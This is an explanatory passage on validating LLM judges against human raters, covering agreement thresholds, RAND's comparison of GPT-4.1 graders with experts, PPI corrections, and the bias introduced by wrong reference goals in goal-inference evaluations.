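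The researchers tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the LLMs passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings. This rose to 47% when the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, though part of that increase may come from having more attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on four of them, including one about persuasion. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

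Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for several raters. When people barely agree, replacing one of them with an LLM changes little. In their simulations, even random answers began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

A judge that passes may still need correction. It can be as good as a typical rater on individual cases and still err more often in one direction, which would bias an average over thousands of conversations. Neither test detects mistakes that the judge and the raters share.

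### RAND's comparison with experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compares LLM graders with expert graders on four open-ended tasks. None of the tasks involves inferring goals, but the study is a useful example of checking a grader before relying on it. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's marks and the experts', as a share of the marking scale. GPT-4.1 received the experts' rubric in a single prompt.

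| Work graded | Number of items | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 235 | 13.4% |
| Answers about biology techniques | 48 | 12.0% |
| Chatbot replies to harmful requests | 596 | 9.8% |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 70 | 3.8% |

More elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into weighted criteria, mostly did no better and sometimes did much worse. With a rewritten rubric, GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. When evaluating goal inference, it makes sense to start with a plain rubric and add complexity only if it brings the judge's scores closer to the human labels.

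The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with nonexperts, using three people for essays and three for biology. Its error was 3.7 points lower than theirs on essays and 5.3 points lower on biology. The headline differences in their report are smaller, at 3.0 and 1.5 points, and the biology difference isn't statistically significant. These smaller figures come from a regression that also controls for each grader's identity. Because every grader is either a person or the LLM, this control absorbs the difference the regression is supposed to measure, and the figures probably compare GPT-4.1 with one particular person. With only three people per task, both sets of figures are only a rough guide to nonexperts in general.

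RAND estimated that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the nonexperts. This is a strong reason to replace the nonexperts with GPT-4.1, but a weaker reason to drop the experts, because their marks were needed to measure the errors. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to check a grader against experts before using it.

Average error also gives little idea of how many labels a grader can save. When the researchers used DSPy, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically, four models all had an error of exactly 18.8% on the DNA task, probably because they gave every attempt the same mark. An error below 19% might look tolerable, but a grader that always gives the same mark contributes nothing to PPI, because its marks have no relationship with the experts'. A correction needs the signed difference between the grader and the experts, which RAND charts separately, and the correlation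 between their marks.

Some of the remaining error may come from the experts' marks. Dev and colleagues suggest that incorrect expert marks and ambiguous questions may prevent their benchmarks from measuring further improvement. On the DNA task, only one expert marked each attempt, so there was no second mark to compare it with.

### When the reference goal is wrong

Every method here moves the judge's score towards the human labels. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human evaluation is the truth and that raters either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the form required raters to choose one of several acceptable answers, the correction reproduces that choice.

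A wrong reference goal is worse, because it can mislead the judge and the raters in the same way. Suppose the person who wrote Zoe's reference goal left out her allergy. The assistant buys almond flour, and the judge and the rater both pass the cart. The human-minus-judge difference is zero, so PPI makes no correction, and the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity don't reveal the error either. If this happens in 5% of conversations, a corrected pass rate of 74% should be 69%, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

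An evaluator could get the missing information by asking a random sample of users whether the assistant understood what they wanted. The evaluator could then apply PPI a second time, with the users' answers as the labels and the raters' verdicts in place of the judge's. The limit on label savings applies here too, since Dorner and colleagues point out that their results hold for any imperfect evaluator, including people. If raters who read only the transcript often miss what users wanted, their labels can't replace many of the users' own answers.
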